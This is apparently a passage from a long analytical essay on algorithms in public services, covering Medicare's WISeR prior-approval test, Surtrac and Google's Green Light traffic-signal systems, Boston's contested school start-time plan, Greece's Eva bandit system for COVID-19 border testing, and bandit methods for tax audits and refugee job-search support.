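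The paper's example uses shelter data from a large North American city, with families ranked above single adults. If there is permanent housing for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, 5.5 per cent of refugees get it and 4.4 per cent of other people do. Refugees' chances are about 26 per cent higher because more of them are in families. Weights of 70 for families and 30 for single adults would halve this gap to 13 per cent.

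Weighting has a drawback that these measures don't capture. In the invented example, it gives 40 of the 100 places to people in the lower category while 140 people in the top category go without. If the categories reflect real need, that is a lot of unmet need to accept for a better ratio. Moon and Guha accept that some needs are too acute for a lottery or a queue, and they don't reject ranking. Their model covers a single round of allocation and assumes that everyone within a category has the same chance.

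They warn that a ranking tool can't make up for a smaller budget, because it can only move a place from one person to another. Governments often buy these tools in the hope of doing more with less, but an agency that cuts its budget because the algorithm has made it "efficient" will help fewer people, and the remaining help will be more unequal in relative terms. Ranking by need also doesn't show whether the neediest person would gain most from the place, as with the restaurants that no inspector could fix.

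### Paying reviewers out of savings

Medicare, the American public health insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, has usually paid for treatment without prior approval. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted approval in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private technology companies review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can skip the request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

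Software can help to approve a request, but under Medicare's rules only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The requesting doctor can then resubmit it, and there is a right of appeal. On paper, WISeR therefore gives people more control than Robodebt did, although the clinicians work for the companies.

The objective is savings, and each company gets a share of the money that Medicare saves when the company's reviews prevent wasteful care, adjusted for its quality scores. A company can therefore earn more by refusing more, which is the same conflict of interest that the Australian senators described. The quality scores and Medicare's audits are meant to offset this, and how well they do so will depend on whether auditors can recognise a wrongful refusal. Some patients will give up instead of appealing, just as many Australians paid debts they didn't owe.

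WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. Lower spending will be easy to measure but hard to interpret, because Medicare sharply cut the price it pays for skin substitutes nationwide in the month the test began. A before-and-after comparison would therefore mistake savings from the price cut for savings from the reviews. Comparing the six states with others would remove that error. To find out whether the refusals harmed anyone, Medicare would also have to compare patients' health, including that of people who never got the treatment and so were never billed for it.

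## Traffic signals and school timetables in cities

Cities have let computers run traffic lights for decades without anyone approving each change, whereas Medicare requires a clinician to sign every refusal. SCATS, an adaptive system that the government of New South Wales set up in the early 1970s, adjusts signal timings to the traffic that detectors measure. According to its own publicity, it is now in use at more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries. In 2017, Boston officials used a program to choose new start times for most of the city's schools, but parents stopped the plan in just over two weeks. Both kinds of program optimise in the same sense as the restaurant formula.

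### How Surtrac times the lights

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed Surtrac, which began controlling the traffic signals at nine junctions in the city's East Liberty district in June 2012. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle that the computer at each junction can repeat every second.

Cameras count the vehicles approaching and leaving the junction. The computer groups vehicles that are close together into clusters, and predicts when each cluster will arrive and how long it will take to pass. It then looks for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay, and sets the lights to follow that order. It sends its predicted departures to the neighbouring junctions, which add them to their own counts. Because every junction does this, each can plan for vehicles that are still several streets away. In the pilot, the junctions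 planned two minutes ahead.

In an invented example, the main road has a green light, and ten cars will reach it in 10 seconds and will need 20 seconds to pass. Four cars are waiting in a side street and need 8 seconds to pass. Each change of the lights takes 5 seconds.

| Who goes first | Wait for each of 4 side-street cars | Wait for each of 10 main-road cars | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 35 seconds | 0 seconds | 140 car-seconds |
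| Side street | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 100 car-seconds |

Surtrac would let the side street go first. The number of possible orders grows quickly as clusters are added, so Surtrac compares partial orders that contain the same clusters and end with the same green light, and keeps only the one with the least delay so far.

A plan that suits one junction can cause trouble at another, for example by filling a short street until the queue blocks the junction behind it. Surtrac changes the lights early when it predicts such a blockage. The ordinary signal controller still enforces safety constraints, such as minimum and maximum green times.

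Surtrac corrects itself in a narrow sense. If fewer cars get through than it predicted, it includes the rest in its next count and plans again. It also uses recent traffic to estimate how many vehicles will turn at each junction. But engineers choose its objective, and traffic data doesn't change it.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested the pilot by driving the twelve busiest routes through the area with a phone recording their position. They did this 13 times under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac in June. Average travel time fell by 26 per cent, the number of stops by 31 per cent and waiting time by 41 per cent. They estimated from a model of fuel consumption that emissions fell by 21 per cent.

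These are large improvements, and traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June, which should have made journeys slower. But 13 runs are not many, the developers did the testing themselves, and a before-and-after design is weak evidence. The old signals were also a weak baseline for much of the day, because engineers had optimised most of them only for the rush hours. The largest cut in travel time, 33 per cent, came at midday. In each of the other three periods, four of the twelve routes got worse on at least one measure. This is possible because the objective is everyone's total delay, which can fall while some drivers wait longer.

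Barlow, Smith and colleagues found nearly the same benefits at nine more junctions in *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (2014). Fortune (2015) reported that the city would retime its conventional signals before the next expansion, so that Surtrac would be compared with better-timed signals.

Outside researchers later compared traffic along a corridor of 23 junctions with Surtrac on and off, a better design than comparing March with June. Drivers made significantly fewer stops with Surtrac, but the gains in travel time were for westbound traffic at rush hour, and midday speeds on one street fell. Surtrac probably helps, though less evenly than the pilot's averages suggest.

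### Whose delay counts

*CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* (Daniels, 2015) quotes the project's leader, Stephen Smith, as saying that each junction plans for "all the vehicles it sees". That description leaves out pedestrians. Suppose that four pedestrians, instead of four cars, are waiting at the side street and need the same 8 seconds to cross. If the system doesn't count their delay, letting the main road go first adds nothing to the total delay, while letting the pedestrians cross first adds 80 car-seconds. The system would therefore make the pedestrians wait 35 seconds to save each driver 8 seconds.

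Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh waited longer while cars idled less, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. In The Pitt News article *Traffic signals get smart*, a volunteer for a local cycling group said that pressing the walk button didn't seem to bring the green light any sooner.

A more general objective would be

$$\min \sum_i w_i d_i$$

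where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the delay of each vehicle or person *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight that the city gives it. The pilot gave every vehicle the same weight, so a bus with forty passengers counted as much as a car with one. By 2019 the weights could vary. Barlow and Kennett (2019), in *Optimizing for Everyone using Cooperative Adaptive Control*, explain that Surtrac could give a bus more weight if it was full or late, include pedestrians and cyclists in the calculation, and guarantee pedestrians a maximum wait. Barlow worked for the company that sells the system.

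Changing the formula was not enough, because a walk button registers that someone is waiting but not how many people are. In Quincy, Massachusetts, cameras count the people at the kerb, and at some crossings pedestrians outweigh cars at certain times of day. When Pittsburgh planned to extend the technology to nearly 150 junctions, Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) listed less idling for buses among the aims.

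Some cities use traffic signals to slow drivers down rather than to minimise delay. McMurray (2026), in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights*, describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, that stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much earlier for drivers who keep to the speed limit. At Portland's first test junction, the average speed fell from 39 miles an hour to the limit of 30. Surtrac would try to minimise the delay that these red lights cause.

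### Green Light

Google's Project Green Light suggests changes to traffic signals, such as a longer green light or better coordination with the next junction, but the city's engineers control the signals. It uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how the signals at a junction work. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Vancouver joined in July 2026 on the condition that the city decides on every change, and that Google has no connection to its signals. About 20 cities take part, and Google has not charged any of them.

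Boston adopted Project Green Light's signal-timing recommendations at 114 junctions between April 2024 and May 2025. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, an evaluation with the traffic-data company INRIX found on average 13.5 per cent less delay and 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions. Google (2025) describes reductions in stops of up to 30 per cent only as the system's potential.

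The Boston figures may be somewhat too high. The project looks for badly congested junctions, and some of these would have improved anyway, because roadworks or bad luck can make a junction look unusually bad for a few months. Comparing them with similar junctions that the city left alone would correct for this. Comparing them with junctions that engineers retimed without Google would be even more useful, because it would help show the city whether Google's advice is better than its own engineers' work. Boston made 81 changes without Google in the same financial year.

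### Why school hours depend on buses

In 2016 Boston spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its school budget, taking nearly 30,000 pupils to school in 650 buses. These figures come from an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times, so the timetable largely determines how many buses the city needs.

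In a hypothetical city with three high schools and three elementary schools, each school needs 20 buses, and a bus needs about an hour between one school and the next.

| High schools start | Elementary schools start | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7:20 | 8:30 | 60 |
| 8:30 | 8:30 | 120 |
| 8:30 | 7:20 | 60 |

Many American cities use a timetable like the one in the first row, although studies have linked early school starts to depression, obesity and weaker thinking in teenagers. A city that wants to let teenagers sleep later must either pay for more buses or get younger children up earlier.

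In 2017, Boston's school district held a contest for programs that could improve its bus routes and school timetable. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won, and described their method in the journal *PNAS* in 2019. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes how the program assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes.

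The best routes for one school may be bad for the city. A single long route needs only one bus but may leave it no time to serve another school, while two shorter routes need two buses that can both go on to other schools. The program therefore works out several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, then searches for the combination that works best across the city.

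The district began using the new routes in autumn 2017 and needed 7 per cent fewer buses. The MIT team reported a reduction of 50 buses and a saving of $5 million a year, with no loss of service quality. The number of buses is easy to check, so the reduction is fairly strong evidence even without a trial.

Louisville, Kentucky, which was short of drivers, went much further in 2023. Hurst (2023), in *Don't throw technology at it*, reports that the city paid $265,000 to AlphaRoute, a Boston company that advertises its MIT connections. Louisville cut its school bus routes from 730 to 600, so each route had to carry about 22 per cent more pupils on average if the same number rode the bus. The Associated Press called the first day of school a "logistical meltdown". The blog post *AI bus route fail* (2023) doubts that AI was to blame, because a cut of that size would cause problems however well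 a program drew the routes. The post argues in its title that the choice of what to optimise usually matters more than the method.

### Choosing the start times

Start times are harder to optimise than routes, because the best time for one school depends on the times of the others. In simplified form, the MIT team's problem was

$$\min_{t} \; \sum_{s} a_s(t_s) + \sum_{s<r} b_{sr}(t_s, t_r)$$

Here *t<sub>s</sub>* is the start time of school *s*. The first sum scores each school's time by itself, for example with a penalty if a high school starts before 8. The second estimates the transport cost of each pair of schools, which is low if a bus can finish at one and reach the other in time. If each of 125 schools could start at any of ten times, there would be 10<sup>125</sup> possible timetables. No computer can check them all, so the program starts with one timetable and keeps looking for changes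 that improve it.

The program could not determine how to weigh teenagers' sleep against the number of buses needed, so officials had to set the priorities. Goodman lists them as later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m., suitable times for pupils with special needs, and lower costs. The district also wanted to distribute the popular times more fairly. It considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal, but gave the others priority.

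On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the changes. According to WBUR (2017), 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27 to 94 per cent. Goodman writes that the whole overhaul of routes and times could save up to $15 million a year.

The plan put the burden on younger children. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 a.m., about two hours earlier than before, and Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* notes that some pupils would leave as early as 1:15 p.m. More than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's next meeting, on 13 December. One mother there, in GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), pictured small children at the bus stop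 at 6:30 a.m. Another, a single mother of five, said she already couldn't afford after-school programmes.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. He admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" in a letter, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The district kept the bus routes and went on working with the MIT team.

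### Did privileged parents defeat a fair plan?

Joi Ito, then head of MIT's Media Lab, wrote about the dispute for *Wired*, and EPIC's *Joi Ito on AI and Real World Fairness* (2018) summarises him as saying that it exposed issues of privilege. Under the existing timetable, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. At the meeting, Chang told parents, whom GBH described as mostly white, that the new times would be fairer. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive that when a change hurts your own children, "it is hard to see the big picture". Withdrawing the new times left the existing inequality in place.

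But Chang's figures show why other families might object. Under the new plan, just under half of the elementary pupils in every group would start before 8. The gap between groups would almost disappear, but many more children of every race would get this unpopular start time. The share of pupils with an early start would rise by almost 20 percentage points among Black pupils and by just over 20 among Latino pupils. Chang and the committee acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's learning.

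Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that the Boston branch of the NAACP, the Black civil rights organisation, and other groups also opposed the changes, saying they would disproportionately harm families of colour. The district had acknowledged in an equity statement that change might be especially hard for poorer families. A parent who works fixed shifts can't easily be home at 1:15 and may have to pay for childcare.

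These costs were not in the district's budget or the objective, but they could have been large. To take an invented but not extreme example, if 10,000 young children each needed an extra hour of care on 180 days a year, at $10 an hour, their families would pay $18 million, which is more than the district hoped to save. Other families would have saved money or benefited in other ways, so a proper estimate would need to count them too.

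It therefore seems more accurate to say that the objective was incomplete than that privilege defeated fairness. This is uncertain, because one meeting and a few organisations can't show what most families wanted. Most parents the district surveyed wanted a start between 8 and 8:30, but that doesn't show whether they would choose a better time over a cheaper bus service. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but pointed out that many families had been happy about the later high school starts, and that some schools would still finish after 4 p.m.

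The omission was a decision by officials and not a limit of the mathematics. Banerjee and Smilowitz, in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), measure disruption by how far each school's start time moves. One of their methods finds the timetable in which the largest move is as small as possible:

$$\min_{t} \; \max_{s} \; \lvert t_s - t_s^{0} \rvert$$

Here *t<sub>s</sub><sup>0</sup>* is the school's present start time. Suppose one plan moves a single school by 120 minutes and another moves four schools by 40 minutes each. Minimising the total change would select the first plan, at 120 minutes against 160, but this method would select the second because no school moves by more than 40 minutes. The researchers tested the method on simulated cases that drew on a real district's data, and judged it practical.

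A strong penalty on change would not have settled the argument in Boston, because the existing timetable was unequal and the penalty would have protected the families who already had the best times. An hour's change also disrupts some households much more than others. Goodman notes that equity could mean sharing the early starts equally, sharing the disruption equally or giving each group the times it most needs, and that the district never resolved which it meant.

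She thinks the district's larger mistake was to ask the public about goals in the abstract and then present a finished timetable, giving people almost no chance to examine or adjust the model. The MIT team's method could produce many timetables with different trade-offs, which parents could have compared. Ito reports in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts similarly called for policymakers to use algorithms more thoughtfully and democratically.

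### Why signals provoke less opposition

Michelle Wu opposed the timetable in 2017 as president of Boston's city council, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). As mayor, she announced the expansion of Green Light.

People will put up with an objective they would not have chosen if it does them little harm. Pittsburgh's pedestrians did not agree that traffic lights should minimise drivers' delay, but they had less at stake than families do in a school timetable. A badly timed light delays someone by a minute, and a driver who loses time at one junction may gain it back at the next. A family whose child starts school at 7:15 has to live with that every school day, and no gain at another school makes up for it.

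Pittsburgh could also introduce Surtrac gradually, from nine junctions in 2012 to 50 by 2018, and its developers could respond to complaints by adding sensors and changing the weights. Boston tried to change the times of 105 schools in one autumn. Goodman suggests that phasing in the new times might have made them easier to accept. But phasing them in would have been harder than adding junctions, because moving one school to a new time saves a bus only if it fits with the times of the other schools on that bus's round.

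## Choosing which travellers to test for COVID-19 in Greece

From 6 August to 1 November 2020, Greece used a system called Eva at all 40 points of entry to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva used the results to choose better over the following days. It selected some travellers just to learn from their results, whereas Surtrac never tries a signal setting just to find out how well it works. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that at the height of the season Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have.

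Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 but could not test them all, because its scientific committee did not yet trust rapid tests and new laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to arrive. Officials planned to test 10 to 15 per cent of arrivals at random. Kimon Drakopoulos of the University of Southern California emailed the prime minister in the spring to offer help, according to a minister's statement to parliament (Civil Protection Greece, *Νίκος Χαρδαλιάς στη Βουλή προς την αντιπολίτευση για τον Αλγόριθμο ΕΥΑ*, 2020). He and three colleagues worked without pay to build Eva, an algorithm for choosing which travellers to test. The government approved it on 15 June on condition that epidemiologists kept monitoring how it distributed the tests. Officials could have switched back to random testing within a day if Eva had ever done worse.

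### What Eva maximised

Eva decided how many tests to give each type of traveller at each point of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, write the problem as

$$\max_{T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{e} T_{x,e}(t)\,R_x(t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x} T_{x,e}(t) \le B_e(t), \quad T_{x,e}(t) \le A_{x,e}(t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tests on day *t* for travellers of type *x* at entry point *e*, and *R* is the chance that such a traveller is infected, so their product is the expected number of infections found. The first constraint keeps each entry point within its testing budget *B*. The second prevents Eva from testing more travellers of a type than the number arriving, *A*. The sum covers the whole season, so a test that probably finds nothing today can still be worthwhile if it improves later choices.

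Predicting risk is enough for this objective, as it was for closing restaurants, because testing an infected person usually reveals the infection. But the number of infections found is only a proxy for the number prevented. The formula gives the same value to finding an infected student going to a crowded bar as to finding an infected solitary hiker. Finding either one prevents infections only if they then stay away from other people.

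### One day at the border

Each household filled in an online form at least 24 hours before arriving, stating its country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person completing the form, and where and when it would enter Greece. In August and September, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day.

The program estimated the risk of each type of traveller from the latest 14 days of test results. A type was usually a country. Once a week, the program looked for regions with clearly more infections than the rest of their country, so it might separate Madrid from the rest of Spain. It could also have split countries by age or gender, but neither improved the predictions that summer, probably because one person's details were used for a whole household.

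Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so the results for small countries were very noisy. For the average country, the plain share of positive tests was a worse estimate than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva therefore used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average:

$$\hat{R}_x = \frac{S}{S+n}\,m + \frac{n}{S+n}\,r$$

The share of positives among the type's *n* recent tests is *r*, the average across similar types is *m*, and *S* sets how much that average affects the estimate. As an example with invented numbers, if *m* is 0.2 per cent and *S* is 300, a country with 1 positive in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.4 per cent. A country with 30 positives in 3,000 tests has the same raw rate of 1 per cent, but its estimate is 0.93 per cent because it has many more tests.

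At midnight the program allocated all of the day's tests at once, because some remote entry points had unreliable internet connections. It had to finish quickly, because every traveller was due to receive a code within five minutes. Each type of traveller had an index that rose with its estimated risk and with the uncertainty of that estimate. The program gave one test to the type with the highest index, at whichever entry point had the most tests left. It then reduced that type's uncertainty as if the expected result had already come back, and repeated these steps until it ran out of tests or travellers. Within each type, it picked individuals at random.

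Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues show in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, using data from 1 September, that adjusting for pending test results made a large difference to whom Eva tested. Without the adjustment, Eva would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.9 per 1,000. With it, Eva tested few people from the first country and nearly everyone from the second.

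At the border, staff scanned the code and sent each traveller either to be tested or to the exit. Laboratories mixed samples in groups of five and tested them together. If 2 people in 1,000 are infected, about 99 groups in 100 are negative and only the people in the remaining group need individual tests, so the laboratory runs about a fifth as many tests as it would if it tested everyone individually. Results took 24 to 48 hours and were then added to the data for the next night's estimates. Tested travellers were supposed to isolate until their results arrived, though *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of a Greek island, describes this as a recommendation.

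### Why it tested low-risk travellers

Eva is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks an action for each case based on the case's features and learns from the result. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying others that might pay more (exploration).

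Suppose that Greece can test 1,000 travellers a day, and that countries A and B each send 1,000. In A, 4 in 1,000 travellers are infected. In B the rate is normally 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak has raised it to 10. The average for B is therefore 1.9, so a program that only exploits would use all its tests on A. Moving 500 tests to B for one day to explore means finding about one infection fewer on average. But if there is an outbreak, those tests will usually reveal it, and switching fully to B will then find 6 more infections a day. If the outbreak lasts two weeks, that adds up to 84. Because the chance of an outbreak is 10 per cent, exploring finds about 8 more infections on average, compared with the loss of about one on the first day.

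The team tuned Eva to give every type with enough arrivals at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. About 40 per cent of all tests went to travellers whom a program would have skipped if it had tested only those it estimated to be riskiest. Most of these travellers were at medium risk, so this exploration lowered the average risk of the people tested by only about 20 per cent. Some officials thought the extra tests wasteful until the team showed them charts of how uncertain the estimates were for some apparently safe countries. Crime forecasting lacks this kind of exploration, which is one reason police can keep patrolling the same places.

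### What the evaluation found

On an average day at peak season, Greece tested 16.7 per cent of arriving households. Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with random testing and with three rules based on national statistics. Under these rules, travellers were more likely to be tested if the figure reported for their country was higher. Each alternative had the same number of tests as Eva.

| Alternative | Infections found, as a share of Eva's, August and September | October |
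|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Reported cases per person | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Reported deaths per person | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Share of the country's tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

The factor of 1.85 is 1 divided by 0.541. In October it fell to 1.36. Compared with the rules based on national statistics, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections at peak season and 1.09 to 1.15 times as many in October. Fewer tourists came in October, so Greece could test 31 per cent of them instead of 18 per cent, and choosing whom to test made less difference.

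Each percentage in the table has a standard error of about 9 to 12 points. Eva's advantage over random testing at peak season is far too large to be chance. Its advantage over the best of the statistical rules is only just statistically significant, and in October it was not clearly better than any of the three. These error estimates are cautious, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

Even at its best, Eva missed most infected travellers. Randomly testing 18 per cent of arrivals would catch roughly 18 per cent of infections, and Eva caught 1.85 times as many, or about a third. The researchers kept the actual counts private, but if about 5,400 tests a day produced 1 or 2 positives per 1,000, Eva would have found 5 to 11 infections a day, compared with perhaps 3 to 6 under random testing.

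National statistics were a poor guide partly because they were late. For the largest group of countries, reported cases lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers. The statistics also covered whole populations, which differed from the people who travelled. Germans who flew to Greece, for example, were younger than Germans in general. Some figures were plainly wrong. Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths for a single day to correct its earlier totals. When the researchers trained models on these statistics to identify countries where more than 0.5 per cent of travellers were infected, the models did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. However, this test treats Eva's estimates as the truth, and those were noisy too.

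### Estimating what another rule would have found

Nobody ran the alternatives, so the researchers had to estimate the counterfactual. They could do so because Eva picked people at random within each type, which means that the tested travellers from a country were a fair sample of everyone arriving from it. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, scales each positive result up or down:

$$\text{infections another rule would find} = \sum_{k} \frac{q_k}{p_k}\, N_k$$

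*N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of infections Eva found among travellers from country *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those travellers that Eva tested, and *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share that the other rule would have tested.

In an invented example, 1,000 travellers arrive from country A and 4,000 from country B. Eva tests 800 from A and finds 8 infections, and tests 200 from B and finds 1. Random testing would split the same 1,000 tests roughly in proportion to arrivals, with 200 for A and 800 for B. It would find about 8 × 200/800 = 2 infections from A and 1 × 800/200 = 4 from B, for a total of 6 compared with Eva's 9.

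The calculation needs exploration, because without any tests in B there would be no result to scale up. It is also sensitive to chance, since a single positive from B accounts for 4 of the 6 infections. If Eva had happened to find two there instead of one, the estimate for random testing would be 10, the same as Eva's total. The researchers limited this problem by discarding the most extreme weights, and the real data covered almost three months, but the margins of error are still wide because of it.

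This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It is close to a trial in one respect, because chance decided which travellers of each type were tested. Border staff themselves chose only 0.6 per cent of arrivals for testing, and the researchers left these people out, so hidden human judgement could do little to distort the result.

A randomised trial, such as the one Switzerland ran on placing refugees, would still have been stronger. Greece could have drawn lots each day to decide which airports used Eva and which tested at random, then counted the infected travellers each method found. The researchers would not have had to estimate how many people filled in a form but never travelled. Independent evaluators would also have helped, because five of the paper's nine authors sat on the government's COVID-19 task force and the other four built Eva. They did, however, publish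 their code and a simplified version of the data.

More importantly, nobody measured Eva's effect on the epidemic in Greece. The country went back into lockdown as the tourist season ended. In December an opposition politician asked in parliament whether Eva was responsible for what he considered too little testing. The minister complained that another had called the algorithm criminal, and replied that outbreaks in Croatia, Spain and Malta had begun soon after those countries opened under other rules. They differed from Greece in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of Eva's effect. A trial could have measured the effect only if some regions had used Eva and others had not, and tourists moving between them would have made the difference harder to detect.

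### What people still decided

Bastani and colleagues call the allocation of tests "entirely algorithmic". The epidemiologists monitored the overall pattern, and the team met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week, but neither the researchers nor the government describes anyone reviewing individual selections. There was no time for such a review in the five minutes between the start of the calculation and the codes. Staff at the border could add travellers to Eva's selections.

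People made the decisions around Eva. The public health secretariat set the number of tests at each entry point, based on laboratory capacity and what the rest of the country needed. Politicians who objected to the amount of testing were therefore objecting to the secretariat's decision rather than Eva's output. Lawyers, epidemiologists and officials agreed on which questions to include on the form.

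Officials also decided which countries' travellers had to show a negative test before coming, known as grey-listing. Officials used Eva's estimates to identify candidates, and discussion usually began when a country's rate passed 0.5 per cent. The task force and the prime minister's office made the decision. In theory the team could have calculated the best cut-off, but officials didn't want to say how many lost tourists an avoided infection was worth, and they wanted to be free to consider other factors. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer. The researchers estimate that a week after a country was listed, arrivals from it were on average 39 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. They also estimate that acting on Eva's figures, instead of waiting nine days for the public statistics to catch up, kept out a number of infected travellers equal to 6.7 per cent of those Eva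 found.

Eva therefore had full control over a very narrow choice, which travellers to test. The government kept the power to close the border to a country's tourists, which would have affected far more people than testing a traveller.

### Nationality and privacy

Amsterdam removed nationality from its welfare model, whereas Eva used the country travellers came from, though not their citizenship. Citizenship did matter for arrivals from countries on the European Union's list of banned origins, because Greece admitted only its own citizens from those countries and tested all of them.

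Eva was extremely biased by the measure of fairness that Amsterdam chose. On 1 September, nearly every healthy traveller from one country had to take a test, while hardly any from another did. This bias is easier to defend than bias in a fraud check, because infection rates differed between places, the burden was a swab and a day or two of isolation, and a laboratory checked whether each selected traveller was infected.

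In WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022), an interviewer asked Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, who would stop other countries from using the same technique to discriminate at borders. Bastani answered that such systems can reduce bias, because they compare beliefs about a group with actual outcomes. That is a good answer for a virus, because there is an accurate test for it, but it would be a weak one for a system that learned from border guards' suspicions, as Amsterdam's model learned from its caseworkers' judgements.

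The form had no questions about health, and the team left out facts such as occupation that might have improved the predictions but seemed too intrusive. The government held the personal data and gave the researchers only coded or aggregated versions. Such data can still identify people. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the only woman in her thirties travelling from the Maltese region of Gozo on a certain day. Anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out her name and then find her test result in the data.

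*ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chelioudakis, 2020) reported that, under the form's privacy policy, the government would delete travellers' data 23 days after they entered the country. It also found that the official website did not make clear how a traveller's country affected their chance of being tested. Specialists could later work this out from the published code. *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread* (Kritikos, 2020), a research note for the European Parliament, questioned whether people can meaningfully consent to a form they must complete to travel, and called for formal assessments of such algorithms' effects.

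### After the 2020 season

Eva stopped selecting travellers when the season ended. In December the minister said the government planned to use what it had learned in its national testing strategy. Travellers still had to complete the form in February 2022 (Greek Government Gazette, 2022), but this does not show that Eva was still choosing whom to test.

WBUR reported that Canada and several European countries had approached the team by 2022, but no other border is known to have used Eva. The servers cost at most $25 a day, so cost was not the obstacle. Bastani also released the code so that other countries could adapt it, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The need for Eva probably shrank as tests became plentiful. By then, Bastani had turned to distributing vaccines and essential medicines in Sierra Leone.

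### Bandits for tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice each year. It wants to audit the people who owe the most unpaid tax, but it also has to audit some ordinary returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide.

Peter Henderson and colleagues, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), worked with the IRS on a bandit method that both finds unpaid tax and estimates its total. It audits suspicious returns more often but gives every return a known chance of selection. In an invented example, the agency has 100 audits for 1,000 returns. It audits 90 of the 100 most suspicious returns, finding $5,000 in each, and 10 of the other 900, finding $200 in each. Scaling up these results as in the Greek evaluation gives $500,000 of unpaid tax in the first group and $180,000 in the second, though the second figure would be rough because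 it rests on only ten audits. The agency recovers $452,000, compared with $500,000 if it had audited only the first group, but it can estimate the total.

In a simulation using records of past audits, the researchers found that their method could recover about as much money as methods that only maximise revenue, while still giving an unbiased estimate of the total. They wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its selection methods, which is weaker evidence than a deployment with a measured effect.

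### Job-search help in Jordan

In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (2020), Stefano Caria and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to choose what support real participants were offered. Working with the International Rescue Committee, a charity, they offered Syrian refugees and Jordanian jobseekers a small cash grant, information about applying for jobs, psychological support for the search, or nothing extra. The algorithm raised the chance of whichever option seemed to be working for people with similar characteristics, such as nationality and education, whereas an ordinary trial would have kept the chances fixed.

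The program used a version of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that chooses each option with a probability equal to the estimated chance that it is the best. This version also assigns some people evenly across the options, to keep collecting data on all of them. Suppose there is an estimated 70 per cent chance that cash is best for a certain group, and the program assigns a fifth of people evenly across four options. The next person in that group gets cash with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 61 per cent.

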